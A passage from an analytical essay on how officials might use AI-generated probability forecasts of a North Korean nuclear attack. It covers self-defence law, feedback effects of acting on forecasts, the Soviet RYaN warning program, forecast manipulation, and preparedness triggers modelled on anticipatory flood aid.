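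A forecast of nuclear use after an American first strike may include danger that existed before the strike, and so overstate how much danger the strike added. A system that assumed a calm month might understate it. The official should describe the present situation in the question and ask for two forecasts, one with the strike and one without, with everything else the same up to that decision.

Nobody can fully grade those two forecasts, because the United States will either strike or hold back, and the result of the other choice will remain unknown. An Astral Codex Ten article points out that an AI system will at least answer the causal question if asked, whereas the rules of a conditional prediction market can't express it. FutureSearch added explicitly causal conditional forecasts to its product after reading a draft of the article, but these forecasts are no easier to check.

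De Neufville thinks the low cost of AI forecasts could make them far more useful for decisions, because officials need to know what would change a probability as well as the probability itself. The official could compare a dozen options in a morning, but she would need to remember that the estimated differences between them are less well tested than the original 3% estimate.

### Could a forecast show that an attack is imminent?

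Even if a first strike passed the 20% test, it might still be illegal. The UN Charter generally bans the use of force between states but allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack begins. Lawyers who accept earlier action usually start from a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States over the destruction of a steamboat, the *Caroline*. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

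Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought an algorithm might help a government decide whether an attack was imminent by estimating how often particular preparations lead to a real attack. It might also help the government compare the damage it would suffer by holding back, the damage it would cause by attacking unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would do in reply. Health officials routinely weigh false positives against false negatives, but Deeks and colleagues doubted that leaders considering war do so in as much detail.

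They also saw serious obstacles. Machine learning relies on correlations, but the circumstances in which states go to war vary so much that past cases may not be comparable. For example, a government may move troops to the border only to intimidate its neighbour. There have also been relatively few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945 to learn from, which they said might be a reason to postpone such algorithms. A state that is quick to use force might also choose different training examples than a cautious state would. They left open whether an algorithm should have to match or beat human judgement before a government relies on it.

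Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that the law should let an AI system authorize force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. The usual objection is that force can't be a last resort years before an attack, when there is still time for diplomacy. They reply that a sufficiently capable system could work out in 2021 that force would be the only option left in 2029, and they argue that the law should apply the last-resort test to the later date. The system would also have to consider the harm after a war and find that acting sooner would probably do less harm overall. They call their position highly provocative and accept that the law doesn't generally allow such strikes now.

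They compare the system to a chess engine that calculates every move to the end of the game. But a chess engine has complete information about the board, and both players must follow the rules. An AI system has no certain information about what Kim will decide or who will govern North Korea eight years from now. The argument would be much stronger if the system could forecast that well, but nobody has a way to show that it can.

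Even lawyers who favour a broad right to act early require more certainty than the official has. Michael Schmitt argues that a state may use force in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur", once the attacker has irrevocably committed itself. Forecasts of 3% and 30% both fall far short of this test, so it is stricter than the hypothetical 20% threshold.

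The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects Schmitt's test in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have claimed the right to self-defence it describes, while the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 120 members, has repeatedly opposed expanding self-defence. He also worries that the test is easy to stretch. In 2022 Schmitt required the attacker to have the capability to attack, but when he assessed Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025, he accepted it as enough that Iran was likely to acquire a nuclear capability in the near term. Heller asks whether acquisition need only be more likely than not or must be shown by clear and convincing evidence, and whether a more destructive weapon would justify acting on less certainty.

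On the last of these questions, the decision rule conflicts with the law. Under the rule, a larger loss justifies acting at a lower probability. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, takes a fairly flexible view of imminence, treating the timing of an attack as one of several considerations. Even so, he would rule out force against a latent threat, however grave, and would require that the state has positively identified a future attack and has no other reasonable way to stop it. On that view, the official couldn't justify using force at a low probability by pointing to the number of people who might die.

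A high probability of attack might not be enough to justify a strike. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, says that if the law permits anticipatory self-defence at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives. Suppose an AI system forecast a 95% chance of an attack within 30 days. If the attack was likely to come in the fourth week, there might still be time to negotiate, in which case an immediate strike would fail this test. Roscini accepts that predictive algorithms could contribute to a government's good-faith effort to judge such questions, but he doubts that programmers could turn a standard such as "reasonably available" into code.

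Other tests require less detail about the attack. One, quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, would allow a state to treat an attack as imminent without knowing where it would take place, if the state had a "reasonable and objective basis" for the conclusion. An AI forecast can be wrong, though a government might claim it was objective because no person had chosen the number. A forecast from a system that nobody has tested on nuclear attacks is a weak basis for killing people.

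Governments already make arguments of this kind without AI forecasts. In June 2025, Israel described its strikes on Iran as pre-emptive and said it faced an imminent existential threat. Just Security reported that Israeli intelligence suggested there was only a short window to act. A forecast could make such claims look better supported without making them more accurate, especially if the government could keep querying different systems until one gave a high enough probability.

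A government that relied on a mistaken forecast could also break the law. In International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston argues that neither the use of AI nor a mistake by the person or machine behind the decision changes what counts as an armed attack. An American strike prompted by a false forecast could therefore be an armed attack on North Korea, which could then claim the right to defend itself.

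On most of these views, the forecast's proper role is to prompt a search for better evidence. If the search found an intercepted launch order and crews loading warheads, that evidence might show an attack was imminent, and the original 3% forecast would then add very little to the case.

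## How acting on a forecast can change the danger

If the official acts on the 3% forecast, her response may change the risk by deterring a North Korean attack or provoking one. The closest historical precedent is the Soviet search in the 1980s for signs of a Western nuclear attack, and historians still disagree about how dangerous that search was.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast reportedly gave a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Its accuracy is hard to judge because Washington apparently acted on it with a diplomatic campaign. Russia withdrew from the city in November 2022 and used no nuclear weapon. The campaign may have worked, the forecast may have been too high, or the withdrawal may have removed the danger before anyone could test the campaign or the forecast.

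Successful prevention also makes accurate forecasts look wrong. Suppose a system correctly gives a 30% chance of war in each of 100 crises, and governments that read its warnings prevent half of the wars. Only 15 happen, so the forecasts look twice as high as they should have been. If the developers retrain the system on those outcomes, it will forecast 15% for similar crises. Governments may not respond to the lower figure, in which case 30 of the next 100 such crises will lead to war.

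Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the government's response to it changes the risk. Suppose the United States will reinforce South Korea whenever the forecast risk of an attack is above 2%, and that reinforcement would cut the actual risk from 3% to 1%. If the system forecasts 3%, the United States sends reinforcements and the risk falls to 1%. If it forecasts 1%, the United States doesn't send them and the risk remains 3%. Officials would do better with two forecasts, 3% without reinforcement and 1% with it.

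### North Korea's conditions for striking first

Reinforcement could also have the opposite effect, because North Korea has said it may use nuclear weapons before anyone attacks it. A law of September 2022 allows this if the government judges that an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction "drew near", in the translation given in *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption* (Watanabe, 2024). *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes other conditions, such as a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that is "judged to be on the horizon". That attack need not be nuclear. Under these clauses, North Korea could start a nuclear war because of its own forecast, and the quoted wording does not specify how certain the forecast must be.

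Analysts disagree about how much the law changed. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* calls it a marked departure from a 2013 law, which provided for deterrence and retaliation and ruled out nuclear use against non-nuclear states unless they joined a nuclear state's attack. Davenport thinks the main points of the strategy stayed the same. Watanabe doubts that North Korea could reliably pre-empt an attack, since nuclear weapons don't make it easier to tell whether one is coming. He thinks the law is mainly meant to frighten South Korea. Because its conventional forces are weak, North Korea can threaten nuclear war more credibly than an ordinary invasion.

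The law also covers an attempt to kill Kim. If an attack endangers his command of the nuclear forces, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The analyst Ankit Panda told The Business Standard (*Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*) that this wording may mean a senior official would have the authority to order a strike, so a machine would not necessarily launch it.

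In May 2026, South Korea published North Korea's revised constitution. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the country's first mention of delegation, and suggests that Kim wants to be sure his forces could retaliate if a strike killed him or cut him off from them. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that nothing has changed, because the 2022 law already provided for delegation. Some outlets, including Fox News, also reported the "automatic" strike clause as new, though the 2022 law had nearly the same one. An AI forecasting system that treated these reports as evidence of a new danger would raise its estimate of the risk because of a rule at least three years old.

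### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but under its Kill Chain plan, it would destroy North Korean missiles and launchers with precise conventional strikes if it detected signs of an attack. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets North Korea's leaders. Watanabe recounts that in April 2022, after South Korean talk of pre-emptive strikes, a senior North Korean official, Pak Jong Chon, threatened to destroy "major targets in Seoul" if the South attempted one. Each side's plan therefore gives the other a reason to fire early.

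38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) proposes using AI to make the South Korean plan much faster. AI would combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors to recognise mobile launchers automatically, cutting the delay between spotting a launcher and firing at it almost to zero. This is one analyst's proposal, not government policy. President Lee Jae Myung's government has tried to reduce tension by removing propaganda loudspeakers and withdrawing troops from guard posts near the border.

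Acting faster would help South Korea hit a launcher before it moved, but would leave less time to find out why the launcher was there. The security scholar Salma Malik argues in The Korea Times that this loss of time is a more immediate danger than a fully autonomous weapon launching an unauthorised strike.

### From 3% to something higher

A careful and well-meant response to the official's forecast could raise the risk in the following way.

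1. American and South Korean commanders read the 3% forecast. They put their forces on higher alert, spread their aircraft among more bases, bring in extra missile defences and watch North Korean launchers more closely.
2. North Korean officers see aircraft and missile batteries moving. They can't see that the purpose is defensive, and their law tells them to judge whether an attack is near.
3. Kim sends his mobile launchers into the countryside so that Kill Chain can't destroy them all at once. He may also prepare to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons.
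4. South Korean satellites detect the launchers leaving their bases, which is one of the signs the allies have been watching for. Both sides now have real evidence for a fear that began with a forecast.

The table applies these changes to the four-stage chain behind the original 3%. The numbers are again invented.

| | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides exchange fire | 25% | 30% |
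| The fighting grows into a war that threatens Kim's rule | 30% | 35% |
| Kim orders a nuclear attack | 50% | 55% |
| A weapon explodes at its target | 80% | 75% |
| Risk through these four stages | 3% | 4.3% |
| Risk of a nuclear attack without earlier fighting | close to 0% | 0.2% |
| Total risk | 3% | 4.5% |

The missile defences lower the chance that a weapon reaches its target, but small increases in the likelihood of the other stages outweigh that benefit.

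The next morning, the AI system reads about the alerts and the launchers and raises its forecast to 4.5%. If officials respond to the increase as they did to the original figure, the risk rises again. Let g be the number of percentage points of real risk that the response adds for each point of forecast risk. If g is below 1, the risk eventually settles at:

final risk = risk without any response ÷ (1 − g)

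In the example, a 3% forecast added 1.5 points, so g is 0.5 and the final risk is 6%. The system would correctly forecast 6%, so an audit of its accuracy would find no error, even though half of that risk came from the response to its forecasts. If g were 1 or more, the risk would keep rising until something else stopped it. If the response deterred North Korea and g were −0.5, the risk would settle at 2%.

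Nobody knows the value of g, or even whether it is positive. North Korea has watched many allied exercises and alerts without using a nuclear weapon, which is some evidence that ordinary preparations don't often provoke an attack. The 38 North proposal recommends a larger, more visible American nuclear presence to deter Kim. However, a measure that deters him in a calm month could frighten him when he already expects to be attacked. The official therefore needs to ask about each measure separately, including how it would look from Pyongyang.

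### The Soviet search for signs of attack

The Soviet Union built a large system to answer much the same question as the official's forecast. In May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told KGB officers that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". The KGB then launched Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of such preparations. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the operation in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which helped with the search.

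In a February 1983 telegram, the KGB told its London officers to find out how much blood the blood banks held, where leaders might take shelter, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. A later catalogue listed 292 signs in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The political signs included extraordinary meetings of America's National Security Council, according to a translation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Others concerned activity in the White House car park.

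Some of RYaN's monitoring was sensible. Its watchers discovered two aircraft from which an American president could command a nuclear war. Other signs they looked for, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, were based on how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war.

Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no indication that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the signs, given them numerical weights or decided how many would justify a warning. By 1986 the Stasi said it could monitor 226 of the 292 signs at least partly. If each of those had a 5% chance of looking unusual on an ordinary day, an average of about 11 would look unusual each day, so an analyst who expected an attack would keep finding signs that seemed to support that view.

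The analysts also had trouble accepting reassuring evidence. Spies inside NATO's headquarters reported that its crisis procedures were designed to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to organise a defence. The KGB and the Stasi concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to launch an attack.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Headquarters was alarmed by the reports it had requested and asked for more. An office that asks an AI system only for signs of a North Korean attack could create the same problem, because the system's answer could leave out evidence that the rest of the country was behaving normally.

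### What the computer did

A special KGB unit also managed a computer program, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The program was supposed to compare Soviet and American strength and give a warning when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider quotes the review as saying that the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that the Soviets depended on it heavily during the war scare.

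The Stasi files give a less impressive picture, mentioning problems with software and algorithms that the two agencies apparently never solved. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, noted that Soviet plans for computers sometimes came to nothing. These accounts may be about different things, since a model of the long-term balance of power could have worked while a computerised list of warning signs did not.

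A model of relative strength is a poor predictor of attack, because a country can fall behind its rival for years without the rival planning to attack. Because the program linked weakness to pre-emption, it could have recommended a first strike without any evidence that the Americans were preparing one.

### Did RYaN nearly cause a war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. According to declassified documents quoted by The War Zone, fighter-bomber divisions had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment with nuclear bombs and keep those aircraft ready to leave within 30 minutes.

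The advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and it thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It also found that the officers running Able Archer had seen signs of the Soviet alert and done nothing, which it considered the correct response. The board said they acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the signs might mean. If they had responded by raising the American alert level, that could have been the second step in a cycle like the one in the Korean example.

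Several historians reject this version. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) also concludes that the usual claim that RYaN was central to the crisis is probably wrong.

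Fischer now partly accepts this view. He wrote that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had "mesmerized" commentators, especially himself, though he still believes that Soviet leaders were truly afraid. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, rejects calling the episode a "war scare that wasn't". It points to a secret speech in March 1981 in which Andropov told KGB officers that international tension was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. Andropov may have exaggerated the danger to motivate his officers, or played it down when speaking to an ally.

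When Jones examined the Stasi files, no RYaN report from November 1983 was available, so he couldn't see what the watchers had told Moscow that week. The evidence for the aircraft alerts is better than the evidence that RYaN caused them. Soviet commanders might have ordered a similar alert for any large NATO exercise in such a tense year. RYaN is therefore good evidence that a warning system can collect alarming data for bad reasons, but weak evidence that such a system once brought the world close to nuclear war.

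### Planting false signs

An adversary who knows which signs a warning system looks for can fake them. In Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), a KGB deputy director, Lev Shapkin, worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. An AI system that uses public news has the same weakness because anyone can publish a false story.

Staged troop movements are harder to dismiss because the troops are really there. In the earlier example, crews moved warheads to missile bases in only 9% of ordinary months, so seeing them do it raised the forecast from 0.3% to 3%. If North Korea also began moving warheads as a bluff in another 30% of ordinary months, the same observation should raise the forecast only to about 0.7%. A system that did not account for the bluffing would still report 3%.

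North Korea might want that higher figure. If Watanabe is right that its nuclear doctrine is mainly meant to intimidate, a frightening forecast in Washington would serve Kim's purpose. Before a real attack, he would want a lower one, and might order his forces to behave normally or arrange hopeful news about talks.

Governments could also manipulate forecasts through prediction markets, because some AI systems use their prices. Suppose a little-traded market puts the chance of a North Korean attack at 3%, and buying every contract offered for less than 30 cents would cost $5,000. A government could then raise the price to 30 cents, implying a 30% chance, for far less than it would cost to move a missile brigade. Other traders could profit by selling at the inflated price, which would push it back down, but an AI system that checked the market before they sold would pass on the false number.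 Averaging prices over several days and ignoring markets with little trading would make this manipulation harder.

Jack Rooney, who runs the intelligence firm Aldebaran Threat Consultants, told The Economist that disinformation is already making social media less useful for predicting conflict. His firm uses a network of human sources to build databases, which some defence ministries plan to use in their own models. Human sources can lie too, but an adversary would have to deceive each one separately, which is harder than planting one story that every system uses.

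### When other people see the number

A leaked forecast could cause trouble even if it was accurate. If newspapers reported that the US government estimated a 3% chance of a North Korean nuclear attack within a month, investors might sell South Korean shares and embassies might send families home. More South Koreans might also want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Support for that idea is already growing, according to 38 North.

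Kim would see the report too, and he might reasonably conclude that a government expecting a nuclear attack was considering a first strike. Evacuating families could strengthen that impression, because it would also be a natural step before an American attack. RYaN's watchers had instructions to look for prominent people and their families suddenly leaving their homes.

If a forecast leaks, the news coverage could influence the system's next forecast. The system might find dozens of articles about American fears of an attack and treat them as new evidence. Running it again without the articles that refer to the earlier forecast would show whether they had affected the result.

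Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme warned in The Economist that forecasts of unrest, sound or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything happens. Even a dictator who already knows he has enemies could use a forecast that named a city and a month to decide where police should make arrests. The forecast would look wrong if the arrests stopped the protests and right if they set off a riot, but in either case its accuracy score would not account for the people imprisoned.

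RYaN is a partial precedent for an AI forecast causing a crackdown, though The Economist does not report a case of this. The KGB's demand for "no surprises" covered threats inside the Soviet bloc as well as nuclear attack. In East Germany, the Stasi applied it to religious, pacifist and environmental groups, aiming to deal with them before they became a danger. Fischer says the resulting intelligence reports contributed to increased repression.

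### Can a forecast calm a crisis?

A forecast can also reassure people who fear something worse. Suppose an official privately thinks there is a 30% chance of a North Korean attack and then reads the system's forecast of 3%. If she moves about 39% of the way towards it, using the logarithmic measure described earlier, her estimate falls to 12%, which is below the illustrative 20% threshold for a pre-emptive strike. The survey experiments in which numerical probabilities made national security professionals more cautious give this idea some support.

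RYaN itself produced reassuring reports. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the programme amounted to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. When NATO repeated the Able Archer exercise in 1987, Soviet observers correctly reported that it was simulating the move from peace to war. But Bakatin dismissed the reports as "window dressing", and nothing in these accounts suggests that they changed a leader's mind during a crisis.

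Reassuring estimates can also be wrong. In 1984, two American intelligence estimates stated with great confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that they had understated the risk and had not led the United States to reconsider which of its own actions might look like preparations for war. If Miles is right about Soviet attitudes, the estimates were closer to the truth than the board believed.

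The argument that forecasts can calm a crisis therefore rests mostly on experiments and plausible reasoning. None of these sources describes a nuclear crisis that ended because somebody read a low probability. An agency could at least allow for a calming effect by reporting falls in risk as prominently as rises. If the official hears about North Korea only when the estimated risk rises, she will have the same one-sided view as the KGB headquarters that Gordievsky described.

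## Planning and preparing without trusting the number

The official can depend less on the 3% forecast if her government has already decided what it would do at each level of warning. The plans should consist of preparedness measures, which reduce the harm of an attack or speed up the response without striking the suspected attacker. Each measure needs a trigger, which is the probability or observed sign at which the government has agreed to start it.

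These decisions are easier to make when there is no crisis. Staff have time to ask a hospital how many burns patients it could take, and nobody is under pressure to choose a threshold that justifies what a minister already wants to do.

Planners can also ask how useful each measure would be if no attack came. A backup generator for a hospital in Seoul would be useful after a typhoon. A stock of iodine tablets would probably expire unused. If a city were evacuated, people would lose wages and miss school, and some would die in traffic accidents on the way out. A government that can't tell whether the risk of attack is 0.3% or 3% should buy the generator first.

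### What the players neglected in Guardian Tiger III

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, spent a year studying how the United States and its allies should prepare for a small North Korean nuclear attack. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the project, called Guardian Tiger III. Garlauskas, Park and Imai (2026) describe it in *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*. The researchers consulted more than 150 officials and outside experts, then ran a three-day exercise for over 100 people from seven countries, mostly from governments and armed forces.

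The study covers attacks that harm American or allied forces and property but remain limited in scale or targets. It leaves out strikes on cities, Hawaii and the mainland United States. The official's question is wider because it would include a strike on Seoul.

The exercise was set in 2032, with North Korea already in a war it didn't seem to be winning. A North Korean torpedo with a nuclear warhead sank a South Korean warship, and the allies destroyed the Kim family's villas at Wonsan in response. North Korea then exploded a thermonuclear weapon over a group of islets that South Korea controls, and later used a very small weapon to disable Osan Air Base. The allies answered with a limited attack that included nuclear weapons, and North Korean nuclear missiles hit Kunsan Air Base. When the allies set out to end the regime, North Korea carried out its pre-planned nuclear retaliation, and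 the exercise stopped there.

The players spent most of their time deciding how to hit back. They generally neglected to protect civilians, limit the damage or prepare bases for further attacks, even though another attack came in every turn. Late in the exercise, the American team was still struggling to decide whether North Korea's actions counted as a limited nuclear attack. Markus Garlauskas, who led the study and was once the top American intelligence officer for North Korea, thinks the same could happen in a real war. After the first explosion, leaders and their staff would have little time to make new plans.

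He told reporters that most of the participants had not thought much about the problem before, according to the Washington Examiner's *US is insufficiently prepared for North Korea to use a tactical nuke* (2026).

The exercise can't show how likely an attack is, because the organisers started every turn with one. A single group of players is also weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. But if experienced officials overlook casualties in a conference room, they are unlikely to do better in a war, when they are frightened and short of sleep. That is a reason to plan ahead whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%.

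Several of the recommendations are preparedness measures. The Department of Homeland Security would publish a plain-language booklet on the effects of a limited attack, and military courses would include nuclear scenarios. Scientists would develop a way to model the effects of an explosion quickly enough to inform leaders and the public. Emergency managers would ideally have advance authority to start preparations once a war begins or nuclear escalation looks imminent.

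Other recommendations involve deploying weapons, such as basing nuclear-capable aircraft in South Korea or putting nuclear cruise missiles at sea. Garlauskas and colleagues expect these deployments to help deter Kim, but North Korea's leaders could see them as preparations for an attack. The government could print the booklet without adopting the weapons recommendations.

### What the allies have in place

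South Korea practises civil defence more than most countries. Its Ulchi exercise in August 2026 was to involve about 580,000 officials from about 4,000 public bodies, according to The Korea Times' *PM calls for drone, AI, cyber attacks in Ulchi exercise scenarios* (2026). On 20 August, sirens sounded nationwide and people headed for about 17,000 shelters and other underground spaces, Cahill reports for KBS in *S. Koreans Take Part in Nationwide Civil Defense Drill*. An app gave foreigners the shelter locations in 22 languages.

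The public drill suits an ordinary air raid better than a nuclear attack. People could leave the shelters after 15 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Nationwide civil defense drill slated for Thursday* (2026), whereas fallout from a nuclear explosion can make it dangerous to go outside for a day or more.

Seoul is planning a shelter under a public housing complex. It would hold 1,020 people for 14 days, with about two square metres each, and would be the first built by a local government to withstand nuclear attack, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul to build bunker designed for nuclear, chemical defense* (2025). The city would need around 9,000 such shelters to hold all its residents.

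Japan's designated emergency shelters could hold 155.2% of the population, but most are schools and other public buildings, and the underground ones could hold only 5.5%, according to *Japan to Designate More Underground Shelters*. In March 2026 the cabinet set a goal of having shelter space for all residents in every municipality by 2030. It plans to equip shelters for stays of up to a few days and to open them to people who can't get home after a disaster, according to *Japan to Secure Missile Shelters for All Residents by 2030*. Research on shelters that could withstand a nuclear attack is due to begin in the 2027 fiscal year, The Straits Times' *Japan to survey emergency shelters in preparation for missile strikes* reports.

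Shelter numbers don't show how many injured people hospitals could treat. Evacuees in the August drill at Seoul City Hall learned first aid and CPR, which would do little for severe burns or radiation sickness. Garlauskas and colleagues include medical assistance among the preparations that would also help in other emergencies, but none of their ten priority recommendations mentions hospitals.

The United States and South Korea discuss nuclear crises in their Nuclear Consultative Group, which they set up in 2023. Its sixth meeting, in June 2026, covered planning for South Korea's conventional forces to support American nuclear missions, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US reaffirm goal of NK denuclearization*. VOA's Korean service reported that the two countries also reviewed how they would consult each other in a nuclear crisis. More talks on deterring North Korea were due in the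 second week of December, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

A consultation procedure would help the official, since Washington should tell Seoul about a worrying forecast before it appears in a newspaper. But the reported agenda is mostly military. A plan for evacuating foreigners or sharing hospital beds would also involve health and interior ministries, and Japan, where many evacuees would probably go.

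### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies already use triggers for anticipatory action. Before a disaster, they agree on a forecast threshold, a source of money and a list of tasks, then act when the forecast reaches the threshold. The United Nations (2020) adopted this approach for several high-risk countries, including Bangladesh, where about a quarter of the land floods every year.

Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* describes how the scheme's designers first identified the help they could give before a flood, then worked out how severe and how probable the predicted flood should be for that help to be worth sending. This order prevents the common mistake of choosing an impressive-looking probability first and then wondering what to do when a forecast reaches it.

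The trigger had two stages. A forecast of a flood severe enough to happen only about once in five years would start preparations ten days ahead. A second forecast, about five days before the peak, would release the money. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN office, tested the two forecasting models against past floods, separately and together. The agencies then revised the thresholds, partly to make both stages likely to activate for the same flood.

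The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June 2020, and the forecast that started the preparations came eight days later. Once the trigger was met, the UN's emergency fund released $2.8 million to the agencies in four hours, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating the Bangladesh floods in 2020* (2021).

The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, by mobile phone to more than 23,000 very poor households. The Center for Global Development says this equals two weeks of a household's food spending. The money arrived about 100 days earlier than the agency's help did in the 2019 floods.

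WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* reports that an independent evaluation found the cash improved families' food security and wellbeing and reduced their property losses. The evaluators compared households that got the money with households that didn't. This is good evidence that the cash helped, but the comparison can't by itself show how much of the benefit came from sending it early.

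The approved plan, the money set aside and the two stages made this quick, and a government could copy all three. Floods come every year, so the designers could check how often a threshold would have given a false alarm or missed a flood, but nobody can test a threshold that way for a North Korean nuclear attack.

A needless evacuation of Seoul would leave people worse off, whereas a needless flood payment in Bangladesh would still have given a poor family two weeks' food money. Kim Jong Un might also respond to a forecast, which a river can't do. A nuclear attack could come without any useful warning, unlike a flood, which usually builds up over days, so anything that takes more than a few minutes to set up has to be ready beforehand.

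### Triggers for the North Korean forecast

The table applies the same approach to the official's 30-day forecast. The thresholds are invented, and a real government would need to set its own. The table uses the median forecast from at least three AI systems, so one unusual answer can't trigger any action on its own.

| 30-day forecast | Measures it can start | Corroboration required | Who approves | When the measures lapse |
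|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Routine work only: drills, shelter maps, hospital stocks, contact lists for Seoul and Tokyo | None | Heads of the agencies concerned | No lapse; yearly review |
| 0.5% to 5% | Check medical stocks and transport, put emergency planners on call, test the lines to Seoul and Tokyo, collect more intelligence | An analyst confirms that the question hasn't changed and the news behind the rise is real | The senior official for Korea | After 14 days |
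| 5% to 25% | Move medical supplies and radiation detectors to the region, cancel medical staff's leave, draft public advice with the allies | One sign from outside the news that is rare in ordinary months, such as warheads moving to missile bases | Cabinet secretaries, after consulting Seoul and Tokyo | After 7 days |
| Above 25% | Publish shelter advice, help the families of American staff to leave | Two such signs from separate sources | The president, after consulting Seoul and Tokyo | After 72 hours |
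| Any level | No pre-emptive strike, no higher nuclear alert, no wider authority to launch | A forecast alone can never start these | Outside this plan | Not applicable |

In the earlier example, the official's system gave 3% and two others gave 0.4% and 2%. The median is 2%, so the second row applies. An analyst checks the wording of the question and the reports behind the increase, and the official approves two weeks of quiet preparation. If the median had been 0.7% or 4%, she would have done the same. The bands are wide because the forecasts could easily be several times too high or too low, and with narrow bands her staff would start and stop work every few days.

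Suppose the median rises to 6% the next week, but satellites and intercepted messages show nothing unusual. The government stays in the second row and keeps looking. If crews then start moving warheads in a way they rarely do in ordinary months, cabinet secretaries can send the medical supplies.

Any extension needs a new forecast, a new check and a new signature. Without this rule, a temporary alert could become permanent, because no official wants to risk ending it the day before an attack. If the forecast falls back to 0.3%, the measures expire on the fourteenth day.

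A high forecast can prompt the measures in any row, but officials can also start them on strong direct evidence when the forecast is low. If an intercepted order told North Korean crews to prepare for a nuclear launch, officials should move medical supplies out of the warehouse even if the AI systems still said 0.2%. Acting on direct evidence also gives some protection against an adversary who plants reassuring news to lower the forecast before an attack.

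In the table, no forecast triggers a pre-emptive strike or a nuclear alert, because either could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Even evacuating families could look threatening, so the government would need to explain it to Pyongyang, perhaps through China.

### What a useless forecast would cost

The strongest reason to plan this way is that it limits the damage a bad forecast can do. Suppose a package of measures costs $2 million a month and prevents $3 million of expected harm in an average month. If the forecast is worthless and leads the government to run the package in two random months, the government spends $4 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm. The measures are still worth their cost in those two months, but the government misses the $10 million net benefit of running them in the other ten.

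If the package is worth its price only in dangerous months, a worthless forecast wastes most of the $4 million. The loss is limited to that money only if the measures don't provoke North Korea, which is why those in the second row are hard to see from outside.

Critics can still object that the money, and especially the time, would do more good elsewhere. Garlauskas and colleagues reply that preparing for a limited nuclear attack is "not a trade-off", since medical help, emergency response and stronger bases are useful in other crises too. They are right about the overlap, but some trade-off remains. A soldier who spends a day learning about fallout can't spend the same day on drone defence, and a shelter that can keep people alive for 14 days costs more than one for a short air raid.

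Governments would do better to buy the shared measures first and make the specialised ones compete for funds. Japan's request for shelter surveys and related work in fiscal 2027 is only about 220 million yen. A 30-day forecast shouldn't settle the very different decision of whether to build nuclear shelters for the whole country.

### Tired, frightened or falsely reassured

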